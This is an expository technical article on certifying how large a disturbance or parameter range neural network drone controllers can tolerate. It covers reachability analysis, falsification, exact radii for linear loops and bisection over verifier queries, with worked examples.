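# Largest certifiable disturbance and parameter ranges for neural network controllers

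## Neural network controllers, disturbances and what a reachability tool proves

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At regular intervals it takes the system's state as input, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt, and returns commands for the motors. Engineers usually obtain one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation, or by training a network to imitate a conventional controller. Neither method guarantees that the controller will be safe, and Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warn that performance can drop sharply under uncertainties not included in training. Researchers in formal verification therefore try to prove that a controller keeps its system safe under every disturbance up to a stated size. Such a proof does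 not cover larger disturbances, and a slightly larger one may still cause a crash. To help locate the limit of what a controller can withstand, researchers can compute the largest disturbance for which a proof still succeeds and the smallest disturbance that makes the controller fail.

### The closed loop

Flight tests of small drones give practical examples of these uncertainties. In *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a single network flew a real drone with four swivelling rotors in a 2.5 m/s wind and with two 0.25 kg weights attached. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar flights with a much smaller drone. Gusts of up to 2.5 m/s raised its average tracking error by 0.016 m. A 5 g payload, a tenth of the drone's mass, raised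 it by 0.011 m when hung from a 25 cm cable.

Wind and payload are different kinds of unknown. The wind changes from moment to moment, while the payload stays the same for the whole flight, though the controller does not know its weight. A standard model keeps them apart:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k), p), with u(k) = N(x(k)).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, N is the network, u(k) is its command, and f is the plant, meaning the drone's physics over one step. The disturbance w(k) can change at every step and take any value up to the disturbance bound, so the worst possible sequence is included. The constant p stays fixed for the whole run at some value in its parameter interval. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which the command changes the state and the new state determines the next command.

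The running example is a simplified drone from *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026). It moves in a vertical plane, has a mass of 1 kg and two thrusters that each produce up to 7 N, and experiences drag from wind of up to 3 m/s. Suppose it also carries a payload of unknown mass. The thrusters can together lift at most 14 N, the weight of about 1.43 kg, so in still air no network can keep the drone up for long if the payload exceeds about 0.43 kg. A particular network may fail with a much lighter payload.

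### What has to hold, from where and for how long

A safety claim also needs an initial set, which contains all states in which a run may begin; a horizon, which is the number of steps the claim covers; and a specification, which is the property to be proved. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a common form of specification, in which every run must reach a goal set within the horizon and no run may enter an unsafe set at any step. For the planar drone, the unsafe set contains every state in which the drone touches the ground or tilts beyond a safety limit.

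These choices change the answer. Suppose the drone, loaded to 1.5 kg, starts at rest at a height of 10 m with both thrusters at full power. Ignoring drag, it sinks about 6 m in the first five seconds and hits the ground after six and a half. "Never touch the ground" is therefore true of this run over a five-second horizon but false over ten seconds.

### How a reachability tool works

The reachable set at step k contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that step, over all allowed initial states, disturbances and parameters. If it never meets the unsafe set, the drone is safe. Computing the reachable set exactly is infeasible for most networks. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) notes that even for ReLU networks, whose neurons are piecewise linear, the exact output set can consist of 2^v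 separate pieces, where v is the number of neurons. For a modest controller with 192 neurons, 2^v is about 6 × 10^57.

Reachability tools compute an over-approximation instead, a simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. The method of Kochdumper and colleagues, which they built into the tool CORA, repeats the same steps in every control period:

1. Enclose the network's outputs. Going through the network layer by layer, the tool replaces each neuron's response curve by a simple function plus an error band, and obtains a set that contains N(x) for every x in the current set.
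2. Combine this set of commands with the set of states, keeping track as far as possible of which command belongs to which state.
3. Push the combined set through the plant for one control period, allowing for every permitted disturbance.
4. Take the result as the new set of states and start again, until the horizon.

The tool then compares the sets with the specification. In step 3 the command stays constant during each period, and Kochdumper and colleagues treat it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. An unknown payload p can be handled the same way, as a state variable that starts anywhere in its parameter interval and satisfies p(k+1) = p(k).

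The sets can be calculated by hand in a small example. Let x be the drone's sideways drift from its planned line, in metres. At each step k, the network corrects half the drift, u(k) = −0.5x(k), and a gust w(k) adds at most ε metres in either direction, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k). The drift starts between −1 and 1 m and must stay between −3 and 3 m over a horizon of two steps.

The crudest tool uses interval arithmetic, which ignores that the command always opposes the drift. It bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, adds the ranges and computes a bound of 1.5 + ε on the drift after one step, although the drift is actually at most 0.5 + ε. After two steps the bound grows to 2.25 + 2.5ε, while the actual drift is at most 0.25 + 1.5ε.

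| Gust bound ε (m per step) | Largest real drift at step 2 (m) | Edge of the enclosure at step 2 (m) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 2.75 | verified |
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 4.75 | unknown |
| 1.9 | 3.10 | 7.00 | falsified if a search finds the gusts, otherwise unknown |

The enclosure has to err on the large side. If it contains every state that the drone can reach and includes no unsafe states, the drone never reaches an unsafe state. An enclosure that is slightly too small could leave out a state in which the drone hits the ground, which would invalidate the proof. Each set is also the starting point for the next, so leaving out a state at step 3 also leaves out all its successors. Errors on the large side also accumulate, but they only make the enclosure less precise.

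### Verified, falsified, unknown

A tool answers "verified" if it has proved the specification, "falsified" if it has produced a run that violates it, and "unknown" if it has done neither. Large sets can lead to the third answer. In the middle row of the table, the drone is safe, but the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, and the enclosure alone is not enough to determine whether a real run goes there too. Akinwande and colleagues state explicitly that an inconclusive result does not imply an unsafe system.

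Real tools differ in this way. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. In one, a quadrotor with twelve state variables must climb to a target altitude and stay there, with a horizon of five seconds. CORA proved this specification in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in just under an hour, after cutting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full initial set and could prove the specification only from a set a hundred times narrower in each direction. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew out of control, and the benchmark remained unsolved. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the gliding drone's complexity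 limited the scale of the reachability analysis.

Finding violations is a different activity, called falsification, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, defines as finding disturbances in the environment that cause the system to fail. This usually means running simulations. One failed run is enough to refute a claim of safety, but successful runs can't establish it, however many there are. Even if the wind had only two settings, full left and full right, there would be about 10^15 possible gust sequences over 50 steps from every starting state, and real wind varies continuously. The test flights in 2.5 m/s gusts are evidence that the controllers cope with wind of that kind, but they don't rule out that some other sequence of gusts, no stronger than those, would bring the drone down.

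A narrow violation in a simulated run could be an artefact, since a simulator rounds numbers and moves in finite time steps. Sasaki and colleagues describe how CORA deals with this. It first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it recomputes that run with reachability analysis before it reports "falsified".

Many tools now combine both activities. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe how their verifier usually does this. It first runs a quick gradient-based search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the whole input region. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into ever smaller parts and tries again on each. If the time limit runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown", so that result depends on the time limit and the settings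 as well as on the controller.

### Three radii and one inequality

All of this concerns a single disturbance bound. Varying the bound leads to three numbers:

- The true radius is the supremum of the bounds for which every behaviour of the closed loop meets the specification. (A later section treats its formal properties.)
- The certified radius is the largest bound for which a given tool, with given settings and a given time limit, proved the specification. The usual way to find it is bisection, that is, repeated halving of the range in which it must lie.
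- The breaking radius is the size of the smallest disturbance found that violates the specification.

For a parameter such as the payload, the half-width of the parameter interval takes the place of the disturbance bound. In either case

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ breaking radius.

The left half holds because a proof at some bound shows that every behaviour at that bound is safe, so the true radius is at least that large. The right half holds because every bound larger than a violating disturbance also allows that disturbance, so none of those bounds is safe.

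In the drift example, the true radius is 11/6, or about 1.83 m per step. The interval tool can certify only 0.3 m per step. A careless search that tries only runs with no initial drift finds a violation only when gusts reach just over 2 m per step. The certified value is below the true radius and the search's value is above it, as they should be, but the certified value is much further off.

The inequality holds only if both computations use the same initial set, horizon, specification and class of disturbances. The class of disturbances is easy to overlook. One competition benchmark, a simple car model, has a bounded disturbance on its acceleration, which JuliaReach models as a constant of unknown value. This is a smaller class than disturbances that change at every step. The difference can matter, for example, if the drone's network over-corrects with u = −1.5x, so that the drift changes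 sign at every step. The true radius is then 2.5 m per step for a steady wind, but gusts that change direction along with the drift can break the limit at anything above 1.83 m per step. Comparing a proof for steady wind with a search over changing gusts may therefore give a "certified" radius above the breaking radius, even though neither computation contains an error.

Results from different tools are also comparable only if the tools analyze the same closed loop. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified a pendulum benchmark that the fourth tool, immrax, falsified. The first three let the network update its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark prescribes, while immrax models the network as reacting continuously. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the continuous motion with a step-by-step approximation, also report that this specification does not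 hold.

When these conditions are met, a radius is more informative than a verdict at one chosen bound. Two drone controllers may both pass at 2 m/s even though one fails at 2.1 m/s and the other at 6 m/s. Similarly, a negative verdict at 3 m/s does not show whether a controller would pass at 2.9 m/s. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, distinguish robustness, which is how well a system meets its specification under a given disturbance, from resilience, which is the largest disturbance it can tolerate. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, point out that the largest tolerable disturbance can also be read as the smallest one needed to falsify the specification. A proof can therefore bound this value from below, and a search for falsifying disturbances can bound it from above.

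## The largest disturbance a closed loop can tolerate

The true radius depends only on the closed loop and the specification, not on any tool. Saoud and colleagues, who call it resilience, define it for systems of the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k).

Here f is one step of the undisturbed closed loop, with the controller already inside it, and d(k) is a disturbance added to the state. The size of a disturbance sequence is the largest absolute value that any of its components takes at any step. For a starting state x and a specification ψ, let S be the set of all bounds ε ≥ 0 for which every run from x with disturbances of size at most ε satisfies ψ. The true radius is then

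r(x) = sup S if the undisturbed run satisfies ψ, and r(x) = 0 if it does not.

The supremum, sup S, is the smallest number that no member of S exceeds. It is infinite if no disturbance can cause a violation.

A radius of zero can mean that the undisturbed run already fails, or that it passes so narrowly that arbitrarily small disturbances make it fail. Saoud and colleagues also give a signed version, which is more informative for systems that fail. For these systems, it is minus the largest disturbance bound at which every run still fails, so its magnitude is the size a disturbance would have to exceed before a run could pass.

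### One threshold for safety and failure

If the closed loop is safe at some bound, it is also safe at every smaller one, because every disturbance sequence that respects the smaller bound also respects the larger one. For example, a proof that the drone survives gusts of up to 2 m/s also covers gusts of up to 1 m/s. This property, called monotonicity, makes S an unbroken interval that starts at zero, so there is a single limit to look for.

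The end of this interval, r, is also the threshold size of a falsifying disturbance. As the previous section showed, no falsifying disturbance can be smaller than r. Any bound larger than r is outside S, so some sequence within that bound causes a violation. Falsifying disturbances therefore exist at sizes arbitrarily close to r.

One falsifying disturbance therefore refutes a claimed radius, so published values can be checked quickly. Das and colleagues analyse an electric motor whose current must stay between 0 and 0.5 for 20 seconds, among other conditions, and report that it tolerates disturbances of up to 0.2089. Without disturbances, the current decays towards zero, its lower limit. By the motor's equations, a constant disturbance of −0.2 makes the current settle at about −0.1, which violates the specification. Much smaller constant disturbances also push it below zero, so the true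 radius for the printed specification is practically zero. Das and colleagues also report 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, so they may have analysed a different specification from the printed one.

### Several requirements and several starting states

Most specifications combine simpler ones. If the drone must satisfy both ψ₁ and ψ₂, its radius is the smaller of their two radii. A bound is safe for the combination exactly when it lies in both S₁ and S₂, and since both are intervals that start at zero, their overlap is the shorter one. In the drift example, the drone must stay within 3 m of its line at step 1 and at step 2. The radius is 2.5 m per step for the first requirement and 11/6 (about 1.83) m per step for the second, so it is 11/6 m per step for both. An engineer can therefore certify requirements one by one and report the smallest radius.

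The radius for satisfying ψ₁ or ψ₂ is at least the larger of their two separate radii. It can be larger still, because some runs may satisfy one requirement and some the other. For example, if a drone descends exactly onto the border between two adjoining landing pads, the slightest gust can push it off either one, so the radius for each pad alone is zero. The radius for landing on one or the other is positive, because a small gust only changes which pad the drone lands on. Saoud and colleagues give a numerical example in which two requirements each have radius 0 and their disjunction has radius 0.5.

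This matters for goals with a time limit, since "reach the goal within N steps" means reaching it at step 1, or at step 2, and so on. The largest of the radii calculated for each step is a valid lower bound, but Saoud and colleagues note that this method does not show how conservative the bound is. They also sample disturbances at random, which gives a radius of 0.0485 with 99% confidence for a motor that must reach a target range within three steps. However, some of the 1,000 simulated runs with disturbances within that radius miss the target. By the threshold argument, 0.0485 can't be below the true radius, so it is an estimate and not a certified radius.

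For a set of initial states, the radius is the infimum of the radii of its states, because a bound is safe for the set only if it is safe for every state in it. In the drift example, a drone that starts x metres from its line has a radius of 2 − |x|/6 metres per step. The radius is 2 m per step for a start on the line but 11/6 m per step for a start 1 m away, so the search in the previous section, which tried only starts on the line, overestimated the limit.

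*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to connected systems such as the parts of a power grid. It models the neighbours' influence on each part as a disturbance, and that part's radius limits how far the neighbours' states may deviate.

### Is the limit itself safe?

At the bound r itself, the closed loop may be safe or unsafe. It is safe if the function f is continuous and the specification is closed, meaning that whenever a sequence of runs that satisfy the specification converges, the limit satisfies it too. "Stay within 3 m" is closed if exactly 3 m is allowed. "Never touch the ground" is not closed, because runs that come ever closer to the ground can converge to one that touches it.

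To prove this, we scale any disturbance sequence of size r by factors that approach 1 from below, such as 0.99 and then 0.999. Each scaled sequence has size less than r, so its run satisfies the specification. By continuity, these runs converge to the run under the original sequence, so that run also satisfies the specification. This argument repairs the published proof by Saoud and colleagues, which uses an inclusion in the wrong direction. In the drift example, gusts of exactly 11/6 m per step can bring the drone to exactly 3 m, which is still allowed.

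Some controllers break the first condition. Their networks score each of a few possible actions, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes such a network for a small car that must climb a hill. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses one of five turn rates every second, from 3 degrees per second left to 3 degrees per second right. The scores may vary smoothly, but where the top two cross, a tiny change in the state switches the action, and the next state jumps.

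Suppose a drone starts on its line and has two possible actions, "do nothing" and "move 5 m to the right", and a badly trained network selects the second once the drone has drifted 1 m to the right. If every gust moves the drone less than 1 m per step, the drift stays below 2 m over two steps. A first gust of exactly 1 m triggers the wrong action, and the drone ends up at least 5 m from its line. The true radius is 1, and every smaller bound is safe, but 1 itself is not. Such a jump makes little difference to the value of the radius, but a drone can be well inside its limits at one bound and far outside them at a slightly larger one.

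### An exact formula for linear loops

For a linear loop x(k+1) = Ax(k) + d(k), the true radius has an exact formula. The loop has this form when the plant is linear and the controller is a fixed matrix instead of a network. Suppose the state must lie in a polytope, a region with flat faces, at step N. Each face i corresponds to one inequality gᵢx ≤ hᵢ, where gᵢ is a row vector, and the inequalities together are written Gx ≤ H.

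Applying the loop N times gives

x(N) = AᴺX₀ + d(N−1) + A d(N−2) + … + Aᴺ⁻¹ d(0),

where X₀ is the starting state. Multiplying by gᵢ shows how far the state moves towards face i. A disturbance that acts k steps before the last one contributes gᵢAᵏd. If every component of d may be as large as ε in either direction, the worst choice gives each component the same sign as the corresponding entry of gᵢAᵏ. The contribution is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of these entries, which is the 1-norm ‖gᵢAᵏ‖₁. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so the worst cases add up, and the state stays on the right side of face i as long as

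gᵢAᴺX₀ + ε (‖gᵢ‖₁ + ‖gᵢA‖₁ + … + ‖gᵢAᴺ⁻¹‖₁) ≤ hᵢ.

Solving for ε and taking the tightest face gives

r(X₀) = minᵢ (hᵢ − gᵢAᴺX₀) / (‖gᵢ‖₁ + ‖gᵢA‖₁ + … + ‖gᵢAᴺ⁻¹‖₁),

or zero if any numerator is negative. The numerator is the slack, the distance that the undisturbed run leaves to the face. The divisor is the total effect of a unit disturbance. If the state must stay in the polytope at every step, the rule for conjunctions applies, and the radius is the smallest value over all steps.

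An example from Saoud and colleagues has A = [0.1, −1; −0.5, −0.2], where the semicolon separates the rows, and N = 3. At step 3, both coordinates must lie between −3.5 and 2.5. Without disturbance, the state moves from (−4, 6) to (−3.184, 0.112) in those three steps. For the first coordinate, the relevant rows are (1, 0), (0.1, −1) and (0.51, 0.1), so the divisor is 1 + 1.1 + 0.61 = 2.71. For the second coordinate, it is 2.29.

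| Face | Slack | Divisor | Slack / divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate ≥ −3.5 | 0.316 | 2.71 | 0.1166 |
| First coordinate ≤ 2.5 | 5.684 | 2.71 | 2.10 |
| Second coordinate ≥ −3.5 | 3.612 | 2.29 | 1.58 |
| Second coordinate ≤ 2.5 | 2.388 | 2.29 | 1.04 |

The radius is 0.1166. The derivation also yields disturbances that break the specification at a slightly larger radius, ε = 0.12. The disturbances (−0.12, −0.12), (−0.12, 0.12) and (−0.12, 0) bring the first coordinate to −3.509, just outside the box.

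Saoud and colleagues also consider the whole square of starting states with coordinates between −4 and 6. In a linear loop, a run from inside the square is a weighted average of runs from the corners with the same disturbances. Checking the corners is therefore enough when the target is convex, as this box is. The radii at the corners are 0.1417, 0.1166, 0.1380 and 0.1203, so the radius for the whole square is the smallest of these, 0.1166.

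The paper contains misprints that affect attempts to reproduce the example. The text gives the box as [−3.5, 3.5] × [−2.5, 2.5], but G and H encode −3.5 to 2.5 in both coordinates, and only that box gives the published results. With the box in the text, even the undisturbed run from (6, 6) would miss the target. The value for the first corner is printed as 0.417 instead of 0.1417. The theorem, which expresses the radius as the solution of a linear program, has ε where 1/ε should be, so read literally it gives 8.58, the reciprocal of the radius. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) has ε in the right place in a later theorem for choosing the controller to maximise the radius. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the control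 input.

### What a nonlinear controller changes

The derivation used linearity to separate the effect of the disturbances from that of the starting state. With a neural network in the loop, the effect of a gust depends on where the drone is when the gust arrives. If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLU neurons, the loop is still linear, apart from a constant, on each piece of the state space. But a run can visit a different piece at every step, and each sequence of pieces has its own formula.

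Applying the linear formula to a nonlinear controller can give a radius that is too large. Suppose the drone corrects half its drift, as before, but never by more than 0.5 m per step. Two ReLU neurons can implement this controller. Near the line it behaves exactly like the linear one, for which the formula gives a radius of 1.83 m per step, but its true radius is only 1.5 m per step. If the drone starts 1 m to the right and gusts push it another 1.5 m to the right at each step, the drift grows to 2 m and then, since the correction is still only 0.5 m, to 3 m.

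A linear enclosure gives a conservative radius. As long as the drift is at most 3 m, this controller removes at least a sixth of it at each step, leaving at most 5/6 of it before the next gust. Using 5/6 in place of A in the formula gives (3 − 25/36) / (1 + 5/6), or about 1.26 m per step, which is a valid lower bound on the true radius of 1.5.

Saoud and colleagues build such enclosures from the smallest and largest slopes of f. As they state it, the enclosure holds only for states without negative coordinates, because the two slopes must be swapped for negative ones. They also use dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, to check whether any disturbance within a given bound causes a violation. They compare the two methods on a car that follows another and must reach a given range of distance and speed in four steps. For the same closed loop, the enclosure gives a radius of 0.0042 and the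 solver gives 0.0121, almost three times as much.

Das and colleagues instead linearize the system around an equilibrium, calculate a radius for the linear system, and subtract a bound on the approximation error, which acts like an additional disturbance. If the error bound is larger than the radius, the method gives no useful result. It also requires f to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks.

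### Parameter intervals

The definition is similar for an unknown constant, such as a payload's mass. Let P be the set of parameter values for which every run satisfies the specification, and let p₀ be the nominal value. The true radius is the supremum of the half-widths ρ for which the interval [p₀ − ρ, p₀ + ρ] lies in P. This is the distance from p₀ to the set of failing values.

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call the largest such set P the tolerance of the controller. In one example, a simulated racing car must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, and two parameters scale how strongly it responds to steering and speed commands. They note that the tolerated set can be non-convex or even consist of separate pieces, and they consider it intractable to compute exactly. They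 instead search for the failing parameter values closest to the nominal ones, which they call minimum tolerance falsification.

The tolerated values of a parameter can form separate ranges, as with a swinging load. A hovering drone carries a load on a 25 cm cable, and someone pulls the load slightly to the left and lets go. Exactly one second later, the load must not be to the right of the centre, because an obstacle passes there. At the nominal length, the load swings back and forth about once per second, so it is back on the left in time. The specification holds for cable lengths from about 16 to 44 cm. A load on a 12 cm cable swings faster and is on the right after one second, while on a 7 cm cable it swings faster still and is on the left again. The tolerated lengths therefore form several ranges, and the true radius around 25 cm is about 9 cm, the distance to the lower end of the 16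 to 44 cm range.

Safety over nested intervals is still monotone. If every length between 17 and 33 cm passes, so does every length between 20 and 30 cm. The failure at 12 cm rules out every interval that contains this length. Cables of 7 and 25 cm both pass, but the interval between them is not safe because it contains 12 cm, so testing only the ends of a parameter interval can't replace a proof for the whole interval.

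A symmetric radius also leaves out some of the tolerance. The cable can be up to 19 cm longer than planned but only 9 cm shorter, so the radius is 9 cm. With several parameters, the radius depends on their relative scaling, for example on how many grams of extra mass count as much as a given change in friction. Two radii are comparable only if they use the same scaling.

### Radius and robustness value

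Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. Its literature expresses robustness, which the previous section contrasted with resilience, as a number called the robustness value. It measures how far a given run is from violating the specification, not how large a disturbance would cause a violation. If the drone must stay within 3 m of its line and its largest drift during a run is 1 m, the robustness value of that run is 2 m. Saoud and colleagues stress that the robustness value leaves out the dynamics. It is based on shifting the finished run by the same amount at every step, while real disturbances act during the run and their effects can accumulate or fade.

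Two versions of the drone can have the same robustness value but tolerate different gusts. Suppose one corrects half its drift at every step and the other corrects none of it. Both start 1 m from the line, and without gusts neither drifts further away, so both runs have a robustness value of 2 m. Over two steps, the first drone tolerates gusts of up to 1.83 m per step and the second up to 1 m. Over ten steps, the robustness values are still 2 m, but these limits fall to 1.50 and 0.20 m per step. The gap widens because the first drone keeps removing the effects of earlier gusts, while in the second they add up.

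## Finding the largest certified range by bisection

A reachability tool checks one disturbance bound at a time, so finding the certified radius takes several runs. Because a system that is safe under one bound is also safe under any smaller bound, engineers can use bisection, which halves the range of candidate bounds with every run.

### The algorithm

Bisection keeps a lower number at which the tool has proved the specification and an upper number at which it has failed to prove it.

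1. Run the tool with no disturbance. If it does not answer "verified", stop, because it can certify nothing with these settings. Otherwise, set the lower end to 0.
2. Run the tool at a large bound. If it still answers "verified", make this bound the lower end and try twice as much. The first bound at which the tool fails is the upper end.
3. Run the tool at the midpoint between the two ends. If it answers "verified", the midpoint becomes the lower end. If it answers "unknown" or "falsified", the midpoint becomes the upper end.
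4. Repeat step 3 until the distance between the ends is at most a chosen tolerance, and return the lower end.

Bisection needs log₂(starting width / tolerance) midpoint queries, rounded up. With a starting width of 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, log₂(1000) ≈ 9.97, so ten queries are enough. A tolerance a thousand times finer needs only ten more. The time per query matters more. At the speeds reached on the quadrotor benchmark, ten queries would take about six minutes with CORA and almost ten hours with CROWN-Reach.

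### Ten queries by hand

The drift example with tighter limits shows the procedure in full. The plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), and the network has two neurons:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0.

Only one of the two terms is nonzero at a time, so u = −0.5x, as before. The drone now starts within 0.1 m of its line and must stay within 1 m of it for three steps.

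If the drift is at most r and gusts are at most ε, the next drift is at most 0.5r + ε. Starting from 0.1, the bounds after one, two and three steps are 0.05 + ε, 0.025 + 1.5ε and 0.0125 + 1.75ε. The third is the first to reach 1 as ε grows, so the true radius is 0.9875/1.75, or about 0.564 m per step.

Plain interval arithmetic does not account for the command opposing the drift, so its bound grows from r to 1.5r + ε at each step. After three steps the bound is 0.3375 + 4.75ε, and the tool can verify the specification only up to ε = 0.6625/4.75, or about 0.1395. Real tools usually provide no such formula, so bisection must find the limit using only the tool's results. In this example, it starts with the range [0, 1].

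| Query | Gust bound (m per step) | Edge of the enclosure at step 3 (m) | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.713 | unknown | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.525 | unknown | [0, 0.25] |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.931 | verified | [0.125, 0.25] |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 1.228 | unknown | [0.125, 0.1875] |
| 5 | 0.1563 | 1.080 | unknown | [0.125, 0.1563] |
| 6 | 0.1406 | 1.005 | unknown | [0.125, 0.1406] |
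| 7 | 0.1328 | 0.968 | verified | [0.1328, 0.1406] |
| 8 | 0.1367 | 0.987 | verified | [0.1367, 0.1406] |
| 9 | 0.1387 | 0.996 | verified | [0.1387, 0.1406] |
| 10 | 0.1396 | 1.001 | unknown | [0.1387, 0.1396] |

The result, 0.1387, is within 0.001 of the largest radius the tool can certify, but it is only about a quarter of the true radius. The tolerance measures how precisely bisection has located the tool's limit, not how close that limit is to the true radius.

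### Why "unknown" and "falsified" need separate records

All six failed queries in the table ended in "unknown", although the drone is safe at all six bounds. The only bound at which the drone can fail is the starting upper end of 1, where a single gust can push it from 0.1 m to 1.05 m.

Bisection moves the upper end after either "falsified" or "unknown", because neither answer proves the property. A better tool or a longer time limit may change an "unknown" answer, but not a "falsified" one. An engineer who switches to a better tool should therefore restart between the largest verified bound and the smallest falsified one, which is [0.1387, 1] here. Restarting from [0.1387, 0.1396] would exclude the true radius.

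The "unknown" zone can be wide. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019) tests networks that keep a car at a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly brakes. The controlled car started between 10 and 11 m, and the lead car's starting positions, from 90 to 110 m, were divided into 2 m slices. For a network with ten layers of 20 neurons, the verification tool NNV proved safety over five seconds only when the lead car started at 100 m or beyond. For closer positions, it returned "uncertain". Random simulations found violations between 65 and 70 m but none above that, so safety remained unresolved for starting positions between 70 and 100 m. For a network with half as many layers, NNV proved safety for all positions from 90 m.

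### Searching before proving

A proof attempt above the true radius can't succeed. At best the tool finds a violation, and at worst it runs until its time limit. A quick simulation search for violations before each proof attempt can often avoid these failed attempts. If the search finds a violation, the midpoint becomes the upper end without a proof attempt.

The number of proof attempts this avoids depends on the tool. In the worked example it avoids none, because the drone is safe at all ten midpoints. With a perfect tool, ten queries from the same starting range would end at about [0.5635, 0.5645], and seven of the ten midpoints would lie above the true radius. A search that found the worst gusts at each of those seven would make their proof attempts unnecessary.

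In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) bisect on the size of a region of states for a pendulum whose motor can produce up to 0.75 Nm of torque. They keep the disturbance bound fixed at 0.075 Nm. At each candidate size, a gradient-based search first looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, they reject the size. Otherwise, the verifier α,β-CROWN has to prove first that no allowed disturbance can push the state out of the region, and then that the disturbance's effect on the state stays within a set limit.

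For their initial controller, this procedure took 9 minutes and certified a region with an area of 8.2 (angle in radians times angular velocity in radians per second). The largest region that the search could not falsify had about the same area. After they trained the controller and the proof's auxiliary function together, verification took 26 minutes and certified an area of 12.5. The largest unfalsified area was 13.1, so sizes between 12.5 and 13.1 are "unknown".

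A counterexample can also narrow the range by more than half. If a search at a bound of 0.8 finds a violation with gusts of at most 0.6, the upper end can move directly to 0.6. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, do this to find the largest change to an image's pixels that can't change the classification, using a handwritten-digit network outside any control loop. A proof raises the lower end, a counterexample lowers the upper end to the counterexample's size, and a timeout moves neither. After a timeout at the midpoint, the search tries a quarter of the way up the range, where a proof is more likely, and then three quarters of the way up, where a counterexample is more likely.

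A range found in this way always contains the true radius, but it may stay wide. The method reached its tolerance of 0.001 within the time limit for only 185 of 1,000 images. In the drift example, interval arithmetic leaves every bound between 0.1395 and 0.564 "unknown", so the range could never be narrower than about 0.42. To find both ends to a fine tolerance, an engineer can instead run two bisections, one for the largest verified bound and one for the smallest falsified bound.

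Elsaleh and colleagues also reuse work between queries. Their verifier, Marabou, splits a problem by fixing which neurons are active, and records the combinations it has shown to be impossible. A combination that is impossible for a set of inputs is also impossible for any subset, so later queries at smaller bounds can skip it. This reuse cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds. The same argument applies to disturbance bounds in a closed loop.

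### When a tool's answers are not monotone

Bisection assumes that every bound below the limit passes and every bound above it fails. This is true of the closed loop, but a verification tool may fail to certify one bound and still certify a larger one.

One reason is that tools choose their approximations according to the input range. The widely used DeepPoly method, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, encloses each ReLU neuron between two straight lines. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) explains that the slope of the lower line jumps between 0 and 1 depending on whether the neuron's input range extends further below or above zero. A small change in the input bounds can therefore cause a large change in the output bounds.

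A small example shows how this affects bisection. A drone starts up to 1 m to the left of its line, and one gust then pushes it up to ε metres to the right, so its drift z lies between −1 and ε. The network returns u = ReLU(z) − z, which pushes the drone back if it is on the left and does nothing if it is on the right. Suppose the specification requires that the drift not exceed 1.5 m to the right and that the network never push the drone more than 0.5 m to the left. The second requirement always holds because u is never negative, so the true radius is 1.5 m.

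For ε up to 1, DeepPoly bounds ReLU(z) below by 0. This gives u ≥ −z, which is −ε in the worst case, so the tool can verify the second part only up to ε = 0.5. For ε above 1, it uses the lower bound z and obtains u ≥ z − z = 0, which is enough for a proof. The tool therefore returns "verified" for ε up to 0.5, "unknown" above 0.5 and up to 1, and "verified" again above 1 and up to 1.5.

The starting range alone changes the certified radius by a factor of three. When bisection starts from [0, 1.8], it tests 0.9 first, the verifier returns "unknown", and the search ends near 0.5. When it starts from [0, 2.4], it tests 1.2 first, the verifier returns "verified", and the search ends near 1.5.

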